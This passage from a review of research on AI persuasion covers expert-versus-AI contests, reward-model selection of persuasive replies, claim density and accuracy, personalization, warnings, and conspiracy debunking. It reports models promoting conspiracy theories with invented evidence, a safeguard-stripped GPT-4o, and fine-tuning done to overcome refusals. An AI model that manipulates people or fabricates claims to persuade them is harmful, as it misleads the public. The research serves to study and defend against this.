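|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
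| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

GPT-5 was ahead of Claude with the plain prompt but came last with the information prompt. The standard errors range from about 2 to 5 points, so the smaller gaps in the table could be due to chance. GPT-5's drop is more convincing because GPT-4.1 showed a similar one in August, from 17.1 to 12.7 points. A model's persuasiveness ranking therefore depends partly on how well it responds to the particular prompt, and a contest that uses only one prompt may underestimate some models.

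The models also had larger effects when they argued for the two policies, the more liberal position, than when they argued against them. For Claude, the effects were 26.2 and 11.8 points. But the people who heard arguments for a policy had opposed it beforehand, and they may have been easier to persuade.

### Champions and canvassers

An earlier contest ended roughly level. In *This House Debates AI*, Llama 3.1 405B took part in 100 debates against 20 experienced human debaters. Raters who didn't know which side was the AI gave it 51.2 percent of the wins, and it ranked sixth of the 21 debaters by average score. The raters judged how well each side debated, not whether anyone changed their mind.

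Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured changes of mind directly in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, which they posted in June and later revised under a new title. Between October 2025 and May 2026, they ran four preregistered experiments, three of them on political attitudes, with 18,978 conversations in total. Participants rated one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, then chatted for a median of 14 minutes with a person or with one of six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic.

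The researchers tried to find the strongest human persuaders they could. They held a three-week tournament in which 1,154 online workers competed across 9,475 conversations, and invited the top tenth or so to face the AI. They also recruited 56 debaters who had each reached at least the semifinals of a big international championship, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues for all the human groups and received £30 an hour to research them. The researchers also recruited canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers and earned £140 an hour.

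The tournament winners and the debaters received a bonus for each conversation, which was larger the more persuasive they were relative to the AI. Like the canvassers, they also competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table compares the groups, with effects in points on the 0–100 scale.

| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
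| Tournament winners | 87 | About 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | Three weeks' notice, about 8 hours of paid research, 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The confidence intervals extend about 1.5 points on either side of each lead, so all four leads are clearly above zero. The debaters were 3.6 points more persuasive than random online workers, so skill and preparation helped the humans, but the AI led the debaters by more than that.

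These averages could hide a few people who persuade better than the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues looked for them by estimating each person's effect separately. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, for a debater, which was 4.0 points below the AI's. Because most people held too few conversations to measure precisely, this method pulls individual estimates towards the group average, which could make an exceptional persuader look more ordinary. Without this adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates were significantly higher than the AI's, but chance alone would produce around 16 if everyone were exactly as persuasive as the AI.

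The AI led on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was larger among people who initially disagreed with the proposal. The AI led by 8.7 points among people whose first rating was at the 25th percentile, and by 3.7 points among those at the 75th.

### Coaching the debaters

Chess and Go players have learned from programs that beat them, and persuaders might do the same. Hackenburg and colleagues invited the debaters back, and 43 returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. A tool let them chat with the AI, read its instructions, and see how far each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's mind and what the AI would have written at any point in them.

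The debaters then tried again on the same issues. They wrote 19 percent more words per message and made 54 percent more factual claims per conversation, so they seem to have copied part of the AI's approach. Their persuasiveness rose by 1.0 point (interval −0.5 to 2.5), which was not statistically significant.

The AI's lead over the debaters shrank from 6.0 points before coaching to 4.1 afterwards. The table gives the lead as 4.6 rather than 6.0 because it uses the AI's average across three experiments, while the 6.0 uses only the AI's results from the same experiment as the debaters. Both the 4.6 and the 6.0 are larger than the most optimistic estimate of coaching's effect.

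The experiment tested only one eight-hour course, which may not be enough to replace habits the debaters had built over an average of nearly nine years of competition. It also had no comparison group of debaters who returned without coaching, so the small improvement could have come from practice.

### Objections to the expert contests

All of these conversations took place in writing. The debaters needed about 95 seconds to type a reply of 54 words, far longer than they would have needed to say it, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. Champion debaters and canvassers also train for speech, where voice, presence and rapport may help them. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that people might be more persuasive in person, but they cite recent studies that found only a small benefit of video over text in political messages, and no benefit from adding attentive, nonjudgmental listening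 to video conversations. Those studies weaken the objection, but they didn't compare an AI with a trained speaker in the same room.

The rules of the chat slowed people down further. Nobody could copy and paste, and human persuaders couldn't start typing while they waited for a reply. The ban on pasting kept people from using a chatbot's text, which would have spoiled the comparison. But it also kept debaters who had done hours of research from using prepared paragraphs, as a campaign worker answering messages might. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Much of the AI's lead seems to depend on how much it can write, since a model slowed to human speed and message length only tied with the coached debaters. The contest let the AI keep its natural advantages, and people with ready-made text might have narrowed the gap.

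The AI's lead over the human persuaders was still 6.0 points in the 71 percent of human conversations where the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, values or open questions than on facts. This suggests that the lead was not simply due to people relying too little on stories and listening.

The persuaders and participants were strangers, so the human persuaders could not draw on existing trust, one of the main advantages they can have. People often discuss politics with friends and follow advice from doctors they know. Hackenburg and colleagues concede that the AI's lead may not hold against persuaders whom the audience already trusts. Their results apply more directly to campaign texts, fundraising and online arguments, where people often hear from strangers.

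The participants were online workers who chose to take part, earned about £12 an hour and often completed several sessions. People who are used to surveys may read long messages more patiently than a voter who receives one unexpectedly, which would favor the AI. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the AI was already ahead in people's first session and held a significant lead in 45 of the 49 subgroups they examined, including groups defined by age and politics. They also argue that participants weren't merely trying to please the researchers, since a much smaller lead was still detectable months later. None of these checks covers people who would never have joined such a study.

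Other professions, such as the salespeople, negotiators and politicians that Hackenburg and colleagues mention, might do better than debaters and canvassers. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an essay for the research organization Forethought, Linch (2026) accepts that AI wins these contests but calls them contrived. Linch estimates that AI's overall persuasive ability lies somewhere between that of the median person and the median professional, and bases this more on how little influence AI seems to have in the world than on the experiments. Linch also defines persuasion much more broadly, to include diplomacy, building relationships and shaping what large groups of people pay attention to. No contest between humans and AI has yet tested those skills the way Hackenburg and colleagues tested short written conversations.

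## What makes a model persuasive, and what weakens it?

Comparing a model with a person shows which one persuades better, but not why. Researchers therefore change one thing about the model at a time, such as its size, training, instructions or information about the listener, and measure how much its persuasiveness changes. So far, instructions and training have mattered more than size or information about the listener, and persuasive models tend to make many factual claims. Warning people that an AI may be trying to persuade them makes its message less persuasive, while telling them that an AI wrote the message makes little difference.

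### Testing one cause at a time

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest test of this kind. Across three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models argued for positions on 707 political issues. The table shows how many points each main change added on a 0–100 agreement scale. The middle column gives the model's effect without the change, compared with the control group.

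| What the researchers changed | Effect without the change | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| A conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message | 6.1 | 2.9 |
| A prompt to use facts and evidence instead of a plain prompt | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 8.6 | 3.5 |
| A reward model choosing replies for open Llama models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| A reward model choosing replies for commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
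| Training Llama models to imitate persuasive conversations | 7.3 | 0.3 (not significant) |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 10.6 | 1.6 (projected) |
| Information about the participant | 8.5 | 0.4 |

Conversation clearly helped. Argyle and colleagues had found no clear advantage for interactive messages, but in much smaller studies.

The researchers also compared eight prompts. The plain one told the model only to be as persuasive as it could, while the others each suggested a strategy, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. The prompt that asked for facts and evidence did best, with an effect 27 percent larger than the plain prompt's. But Chen and colleagues found that a similar prompt made GPT-5 less persuasive. Moral appeals and deep canvassing, a technique that relies on nonjudgmental listening and personal stories, both did worse than the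 plain prompt. People may find these techniques less convincing from a machine, so the result doesn't show that they are weak in general.

The two versions of GPT-4o are probably about the same size, so the gap between them most likely comes from post-training, the training a model receives after its general training. OpenAI doesn't publish the details, so outsiders can't tell which part of post-training made the newer version more persuasive. To find out what post-training can do, Hackenburg and colleagues themselves trained models to persuade.

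### How a reward model chooses replies

Their most successful method left the chatbot as it was and added a second model, called a reward model, to choose among its replies. It works in four steps:

1. Researchers collect many persuasive conversations and record how far each participant's opinion moved. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations with GPT-4o.
2. They train the reward model on these records to predict how much a possible reply would change the participant's mind, given the conversation so far.
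3. In a new conversation, the chatbot drafts several replies at each turn. In this study it drafted at least 12.
4. The reward model scores the drafts, and the participant sees only the one with the highest score.

The gain depends on how much the drafts differ in persuasiveness and how accurately the reward model predicts it. If the drafts' persuasiveness followed a bell curve and the predictions were perfect, the best of 12 would on average be about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean. With 100 drafts it would be only 2.5, so extra drafts soon add little. If all 12 drafts are nearly the same, choosing the best one gains almost nothing. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that this is why commercial models, whose replies may vary less, gained only 0.6 points.

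The paper's abstract reports that post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51 percent. On average, the reward model made the Llama models about 32 percent more persuasive and the commercial models about 6 percent more persuasive. Even so, it made a Llama model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Anyone can download and modify a model like this, so a developer's safeguards on its most powerful models would not stop a determined propagandist.

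The researchers also fine-tuned Llama models to imitate the 9,000 most persuasive conversations from their first experiment. This had no significant effect on persuasiveness. One possible reason is that some of those conversations succeeded because the participant was easy to persuade, so the models had little to learn from them.

In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern when they trained a small Llama model in three stages. They first trained it on text from conspiracy websites, because it otherwise refused requests to be persuasive. They then trained it on persuasive arguments that Anthropic had collected. In the last stage, preference optimization, they gave it pairs of arguments for the same claim and trained it to favor the one that had changed readers' minds more. After each stage, the model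 wrote texts on ten political issues. Then 835 Americans read texts from one of the three stages, from GPT-4 or from a neutral source.

Readers' opinions changed by an average of 0.10 scale points after the conspiracy stage, 0.18 after the persuasive arguments and 0.19 after preference optimization. The second stage increased persuasion by 0.30 standard deviations, and the third added almost nothing. But the second stage started from a model that had just learned to write like a conspiracy website, so some of the gain may come from undoing that style. The preference pairs came from the same dataset as the persuasive arguments, which left the model little new to learn in the third stage.

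There are other reasons to be cautious about the study. GPT-4 had a persuasive prompt and personal data, yet it moved readers no more than the neutral text did, whereas most other experiments have found its messages persuasive. A supplementary analysis found that GPT-4 moved readers more than the neutral text did at low, medium and high starting opinions, which is hard to reconcile with equal averages. Dalmiere and colleagues did not preregister the study, and they point out that they didn't test whether the last two stages were equivalent. They considered it purely questionnaire research, so no ethics board reviewed it, though participants gave consent and were debriefed.

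### Slowing the AI to human speed

In their 2026 contests between AI and expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues tested how much the AI's speed and long messages matter by making some of its replies as short and slow as a debater's. They aimed for an average of 51 words and 92 seconds per message. The models followed instructions about length only loosely, so the researchers adjusted the requested length every day, asking for shorter messages if earlier ones had been too long. The final average was 55 words, compared with 294 for the unrestricted AI.

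The restriction cut the AI's lead over the coached debaters from 4.1 points to 0.0. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.7 points behind to 1.6 points ahead, so the restricted AI and the debaters were close to equal. Participants exchanged about as many messages with the restricted AI as with the unrestricted one, so shorter conversations can't explain the drop.

Since participants were randomly assigned to one version or the other, this is strong evidence that speed and length together cause much of the AI's advantage, but it doesn't show how much each contributes. A participant who waits a minute and a half for each short reply has more time to think of objections, and may also get bored. Participants rated the restricted AI about 12 points lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned. Their ratings for enjoying the conversation and feeling understood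 were also 6 to 7 points lower, so the restriction affected more than the amount of information.

### Claim density

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI wins mainly because it fits more information into a conversation. They measure this by claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims, true or not, that a persuader makes in a conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation, and the restricted AI made about 12.

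The 2025 experiments had already suggested this. When Hackenburg and colleagues prompted the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with a 0.3-point increase in persuasion. Across all the AI versions they tested, the number of claims per conversation accounted for 44 percent of the variation in persuasiveness.

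The relationship between the number of claims and persuasiveness looked even closer in the 2026 contests. Hackenburg and colleagues plotted the average persuasiveness of 13 groups of human and AI persuaders against the logarithm of their average number of claims. A straight line accounted for 89 percent of the variation between groups (R² = 0.89). It fitted about equally well for the humans alone and the AI versions alone, so the difference between people and machines doesn't fully explain the pattern.

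Claims explain 89 percent of the variation among the 13 points, not 89 percent of why individual people changed their minds. Each point is an average over many conversations, and averaging removes most of the differences between people. With only 13 points, R² is also very uncertain, with a rough 95 percent interval from 0.67 to 0.97. Even that interval treats the groups as unrelated, although the same debaters appear both before and after coaching.

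A correlation like this can't prove that the claims cause the persuasion, either. The researchers randomized which persuader each participant got, but not how many claims each conversation contained. A persuader who makes many claims usually also writes more, and may be better informed or better organized. But when the researchers put the number of claims and the number of words into the same statistical model, claims had the stronger association with persuasion. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* had linked a model's advantage to an emphatic style, but that doesn't explain the AI's lead here, because the AI used fewer words such as "absolutely" than the human persuaders did.

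The comparison with the coached debaters fits the theory less well. Coaching increased their claims by 54 percent, or only about 1.6 per conversation, which implies that they ended up making between four and five. The restricted AI made more than twice as many but was only as persuasive as the debaters. The debaters' individual claims were apparently more persuasive, or some other strength made up for their making fewer.

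Even if claims do cause persuasion, they could do so in several ways. Each claim might add a little to the case. A long list might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular listener. Or listeners might take a large number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without thinking much about any of them. Hackenburg and colleagues say their data can't distinguish between these explanations. The last comes closest to manipulation, because it bypasses people's reasoning about the arguments. An experiment could test the role of claims more directly by randomly varying how many claims messages contain while keeping message length and speed the same.

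### Persuasion and accuracy

Models that make more claims also tend to make a larger share of false ones. For the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims on a scale from 0 to 100, and counted those rated above 50 as accurate. The model's ratings correlated strongly with those of professional fact-checkers (0.84). It rated 81 percent of the claims as accurate, but that share fell in several of the cases where persuasiveness rose.

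| Change | Gain in persuasion (points) | Change in share of accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Reward model for Llama models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Fine-tuning Llama models on persuasive conversations | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |

The facts-and-evidence prompt also reduced the share of accurate claims, from 78 to 62 percent for the newer GPT-4o, and from 70 to 56 percent for GPT-4.5 in one of the experiments. The researchers estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, prompt, training and personalization. Such an AI would move people by 15.9 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by 26.1 points. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation, nearly seven of them (30 percent) inaccurate, compared with about one in 5.6 (16 percent) for the average version.

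The false claims could be making these models persuasive, or they could be a side effect of making so many claims. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by telling one Llama model to make up information. It became no more persuasive, which suggests a side effect. But the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test. Comparing all the versions of the AI gives better evidence. Versions that made more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

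Inaccurate claims don't seem to make a persuader less convincing either. In the 2026 contests, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was also as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. If listeners can't tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, the accuracy of a persuasive AI depends mostly on the people who build and instruct it.

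### Model size

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, tested whether models become much more persuasive simply by growing. They collected 720 single messages by 24 models, from one with 70 million parameters to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and showed them to part of a sample of 25,982 Americans. Persuasiveness rose by 1.26 points for each roughly 2.7-fold increase in model size.

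Persuasiveness rises with the logarithm of a model's size, so each doubling adds 1.26 × ln 2, or about 0.9 points. Growing from 150 to 300 billion parameters adds as much as growing from 7 to 14 billion, but requires about 20 times as many extra parameters. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were not significantly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters.

Larger models seem to have been more persuasive largely because they more reliably wrote clear text that stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. When the researchers adjusted for this, size no longer had a significant effect. The most capable models already had perfect scores on this measure, so they could not improve on it. However, the researchers had not planned this analysis, and the journal version more cautiously calls this reliability a possible explanation.

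That version, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025), also dropped the phrase "scaling law" from the title. A curve that flattens faster fitted the data better than the logarithmic one. On that curve, a message from a model with 30 trillion parameters would be only about 1.25 points more persuasive than one from a model with 300 billion. None of the models had been specially trained to persuade, so the results apply only to increases in size.

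Size may matter more in conversation. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues measured size by the computing power used in training. A tenfold increase added 1.8 points among models they had trained for conversation in the same way, but only an estimated 0.3 points among commercial models, with an interval from −1.2 to 1.9. The newer version of GPT-4o was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which are probably much larger. Newer models can therefore be more persuasive without being larger, so the flattening curve for size is a poor guide to how persuasive future models will be.

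### Personalization

Personalization means adapting a message to what the persuader knows or infers about its recipient. Political campaigns call it microtargeting. Personalization can help only if different people respond to different arguments. If the same argument for free buses works best on nearly everyone, knowing a voter's age or party won't make the message much more persuasive.

Early studies seemed to show that personalizing messages works. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3 write pairs of iPhone advertisements, such as one for an outgoing person and one for a quiet person. Participants compared the two, and more extraverted people tended to prefer the advertisement for extraverts. The researchers found similar patterns for openness and conscientiousness but not for agreeableness. Telling participants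 that an AI had tailored the advertisements to different personalities did not significantly change their preferences.

In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) asked GPT-3 and ChatGPT to rewrite political advertisements for people who were more or less open to new experiences. Readers rated ChatGPT's versions as slightly more persuasive when the advertisement matched their personality, while the result for GPT-3 narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers estimate that better matching would persuade 2,490 more people per 100,000. But they count a reader as persuaded if the reader rates an advertisement's persuasiveness above the middle of a five-point scale, which someone could do without changing their mind about the issue.

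When researchers measured opinions directly, the advantage mostly disappeared. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write a message for each participant on the spot, using up to nine facts about them, such as age and party. Other participants read a generic message or one tailored to the wrong kind of person. The generic messages moved opinions by 6.2 points, the correctly tailored ones by 4.8 and the wrongly tailored ones by 3.1. Generic and correctly tailored messages did not differ significantly overall, but the generic ones did significantly better on two of the four issues. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have relied on stereotypes that put readers off.

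The 2025 experiments were large enough to detect a small benefit from personal data. Hackenburg and colleagues gave models the participant's first rating and explanation, and in some cases also trained them on data such as age and party. On average this added 0.4 points, with an interval from 0.2 to 0.6, and no method added more than 1 point. A benefit this small would be too small to detect in most other studies, including the debates between GPT-4 and ordinary people, where the effect of personal data is no longer significant after the correction. None of these experiments gave a model months of private conversations with the same person, which might reveal much more than a short questionnaire.

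### Labels and political bias

One proposal for protecting people is to label AI-written text, as the European Union's AI Act requires in some cases. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* found that such labels did not significantly change how persuasive messages were, even though nearly 95 percent of the people who saw an AI label believed it. Older readers were an exception, since messages with an AI label persuaded them about 3 points less than the same messages with a human label.

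Other research is less consistent. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey by Rogiers and colleagues, describes an experiment in which readers found arguments significantly less persuasive when they were labeled as AI-written. But that experiment measured how readers judged the arguments, not whether they changed their opinions. The labeling experiment also used messages full of evidence, which may convince people regardless of who wrote them. A label might matter more for a personal story, since an AI has no life experiences to describe.

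People become more resistant when they think that the AI favors their political opponents. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who disagreed with most academic economists on a question such as rent control or trade deficits. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the other party. A stronger version added true information about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Republicans read about his donations to Democrats, and Democrats read about the million dollars he gave to Donald Trump's inaugural fund. ChatGPT then tried to change the minds of all the participants over three rounds of conversation, under instructions not to make up evidence.

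Without a message, participants' agreement with their original view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the stronger message, it fell by 0.86, a 28 percent reduction in persuasion (interval 16 to 40 percent). The share of people who completely reversed their view dropped from 34 to 22 percent. A general notice that AI systems can be biased had no detectable effect.

The message may have worked by making participants argue back. In the transcripts, those who had read the stronger version wrote more and challenged ChatGPT more, but they were not noticeably more dismissive. Their resistance was not clearly a good outcome, because ChatGPT was presenting the consensus among economists. Suspicion that protects people from propaganda can also keep them from correcting their mistakes, and a politician could create it by attacking a chatbot as biased.

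### A short warning

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a warning that takes less than a minute to read and doesn't mention political parties. It explains that language models can sound confident while being wrong, can be instructed to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side of an issue. In two preregistered experiments, 3,208 Americans talked with a model that tried to change their political views, and some of them read the warning first. The first experiment used GPT-4.1 and the second Grok 4.5.

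Across the experiments, warnings reduced opinion change by 48 percent (interval 37 to 60 percent), an average of 2.1 points on the 0–100 scale. Some participants in the second experiment also learned which position the model would argue for, but this made no significant difference. Knowing that a model might have a hidden goal seems to have been enough. DiGiuseppe and Robison's general notice may not have worked because it described bias as a flaw that developers try to correct rather than as an attempt to persuade.

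The warning's true effect could be larger or smaller than 48 percent. Every participant talked to a persuasive model, so the experiments have no control group to show how much opinions would have changed anyway. The models usually argued against people's first answers, and extreme answers tend to drift towards the middle when people repeat a question, so some of this drift may have been counted as persuasion. If the warning doesn't affect the drift, it reduced actual persuasion by more than 48 percent. But people who have just read a warning about manipulation may guess that the researchers want to see resistance, and report less change than they feel.

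The warning did not significantly reduce general trust in AI, which fell by 0.8 points on a 0–100 scale (interval from a fall of 2.4 to a rise of 0.7). But Orchinik and Rand did not test whether warned participants still accept accurate corrections, which they leave to future research. Participants also read the warning just before the conversation, when it was easiest to remember. Someone running a covert campaign would have no reason to display it, so people would have to see the warning elsewhere and still remember it when they talked to the campaign's chatbot.

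## Can models talk people out of conspiracy theories, or into them?

Persuasion can also correct mistaken beliefs, and much of the research on this concerns conspiracy theories. In 2024, researchers reported that a short conversation with GPT-4 Turbo reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they favored by about 20 percent, and that the change lasted at least two months. In 2026, some of the same researchers found that models could increase belief in conspiracy theories about as much as they could reduce it. Telling a model to use only accurate arguments made it much worse at promoting these theories, but it remained about as good at debunking them as before.

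### The 2024 experiments

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, tested whether people who believe conspiracy theories had never heard a good answer to their own evidence. One common explanation is instead that the theories meet a psychological need, such as a sense of control, in which case facts should have little effect. Two people can believe the same theory for different reasons, so a general rebuttal may not address what convinced either of them, but a model can respond to each person's reasons.

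The first experiment took place in January 2024 and had five steps:

1. Participants described a conspiracy theory they found credible and the evidence that had led them to believe it.
2. GPT-4 Turbo summarized the theory in one sentence, and participants rated their belief in it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers excluded anyone who rated it below 50.
3. The researchers randomly assigned 60 percent of participants to discuss the theory with GPT-4 Turbo. The model received each person's evidence and rating, and an instruction to change their mind. The others chatted with it about a neutral topic, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.
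4. The conversation lasted three rounds, or about eight minutes on average. Participants knew they were talking to an AI.
5. Participants rated the same sentence again immediately, after 10 days and after two months.

Belief fell by 16.8 points more among participants who discussed their theories than among the control group (95 percent confidence interval: 13.8 to 19.7). A second, very similar experiment found a difference of 12.3 points, and a third experiment, with less attentive participants, found 11.0.

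The "20 percent" in the paper's abstract is the average fall relative to people's starting belief, not the share of participants who gave up their theory. A person who moves from 80 to 64 has lost 20 percent of their belief but still thinks the theory is more likely true than false. In the first experiment, 27 percent of those who discussed their theory ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2 percent of the control group.

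Average belief then stayed almost the same for two months. About 14 percent of participants didn't complete the follow-up, but even if they had all returned to their original belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points. The conversations also slightly reduced belief in conspiracy theories they didn't cover.

The effect was smaller, at 5.8 points (interval 0.3 to 11.4), among participants who considered the theory most important to their view of the world. All participants had signed up for paid surveys, and Costello and colleagues doubt that many committed believers would choose to talk to a debunking chatbot.

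The researchers hired a professional fact-checker, who examined all 128 claims the model made in a set of example conversations about 11 kinds of theory. The fact-checker rated 127 claims true, one misleading and none false. Even with a random sample of this size, around 2 percent of all the model's claims could have been false. About 1 percent of participants named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's mind-control experiments. The conversations did not significantly reduce their belief, but this group was too small for a reliable estimate.

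### Errors in the published data

In June 2026, the journal *Science* published *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, in which Phelan warned readers that the researchers had not screened participants exactly as the paper described and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public dataset. The researchers had reported both problems to the journal themselves and supplied a new analysis.

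In September, Costello and colleagues released corrected data. The main analyses now include 2,044 believers instead of 2,190, and belief still falls by about 20 percent. The more detailed figures above come from the original paper, so some may change slightly. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* (2026), the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the main result in two experiments of their own.

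### Why the conversations work

The model might have persuaded people with its facts, its politeness or its reputation as a neutral machine. For *Just the facts* (2025), Costello, Pennycook and Rand tested eight versions of the debunking conversation on 1,297 participants in total, and the effect persisted in most of them. According to the ADL, an American organization that fights antisemitism, the research shows that the effect comes mainly from the facts in the model's replies. The ADL also describes a trial in which short conversations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories. These findings are consistent with the link between claim density and persuasion in political conversations.

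Whether people think they are talking to an AI or a human seems to matter less. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) presented the same kind of chatbot to some of their 955 participants as an AI and to others as a human. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 12 points either way, according to Dolan's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (2025). *Chatbots Reduce Health-Related Conspiracy Beliefs* concludes that chatbots work despite being perceived as AI, which would mean that the AI label slightly weakens the effect. Neither study supports the idea that people change their minds because they see AI as especially trustworthy.

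Appealing to people's values doesn't seem to add much either. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, recruited 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. One chatbot tailored its information to the participant's claim, and another also tailored its arguments to the participant's values. Both reduced belief more than a neutral conversation or a simple statement that the claim was wrong, and their effects did not differ significantly. But both chatbots checked the participant's claims against the facts, so the study didn't test an appeal to values alone.

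Debunking a new theory with facts should be harder, because there may be little reliable evidence yet and the model's training data may not cover the event. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* tested this with 789 Americans in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. Uko (2026), in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, reports that conversations with chatbots can reduce belief at this early stage too.

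If people respond to what a model presents as facts, they might also respond to false claims and misleading selections of true ones. The 2024 experiments could not test this, because the model always argued against the conspiracy theory.

### Arguing for a conspiracy theory

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested both directions in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it between 25 and 75. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a model that argued for or against the theory. Starting with undecided people made the comparison fair, because committed believers and skeptics differ in many other ways. About nine in ten of the theories were false, according to an automated fact-check.

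The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that the research group FAR.AI had retrained to remove almost all its safeguards. The second used the standard version. In both, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence, whichever side it argued. The third also used the standard version, but with instructions to make only accurate arguments. The fourth used newer models and again allowed them to invent evidence. The table shows the average change in belief on the 0–100 scale.

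| Model | Rise after arguments for the theory | Fall after arguments against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, accurate arguments only | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

Without the accuracy instruction, models were not consistently better at debunking conspiracy theories than at promoting them. GPT-4o was about equally persuasive in both directions, Claude was more persuasive when promoting theories, and Gemini was more persuasive when debunking them. Removing GPT-4o's safeguards made little difference because the standard version also promoted the theory in 97 percent of conversations.

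The 13.6-point rise equals 1.19 standard deviations, which looks very large only because everyone started between 25 and 75, so the ratings were less spread out. With the wider spread in the free-bus example, the same rise would be about 0.5 standard deviations.

The experiments had no control group because earlier experiments had found almost no change among people who chatted about something else. The comparison between debunking and promotion is accurate only if people's belief ratings would have stayed about the same without persuasion. If ratings tended to fall by one point anyway, debunking would look one point stronger than it is and promotion one point weaker.

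Debunking produced more large changes in belief than promoting a theory did. In the first experiment, 16 percent of people moved at least 40 points towards the model's side when it argued against a theory, compared with 7 percent when it argued for one. Costello and colleagues noticed this after seeing the data, but it appeared again in the fourth experiment. The scale may explain part of the gap, because the average starting belief was 55 out of 100, which left more room to fall than to rise. If the ratings roughly followed a bell curve, about two-thirds of participants could have risen by 40 points and about nine-tenths could have fallen by 40, a difference too small to explain the whole gap.

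In the first two experiments, people also seemed to prefer the model that promoted the theory to the one that debunked it. They rated it as more collaborative, its arguments as stronger and its information as newer to them, and they considered it no more biased. In the first experiment, their trust in AI also rose more after talking to it. Participants had chosen theories they found partly credible, so this model was agreeing with their suspicions. The paper is inconsistent about whether the preference holds across all four experiments, because a pooled analysis reports higher ratings for the debunking model.

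### An instruction to use only accurate arguments

In the third experiment, the researchers no longer allowed GPT-4o to invent evidence and told it to always use accurate and truthful arguments. It became roughly two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories than before, while its effectiveness at debunking them did not change significantly. The researchers label these results exploratory because they had not preregistered this experiment separately.

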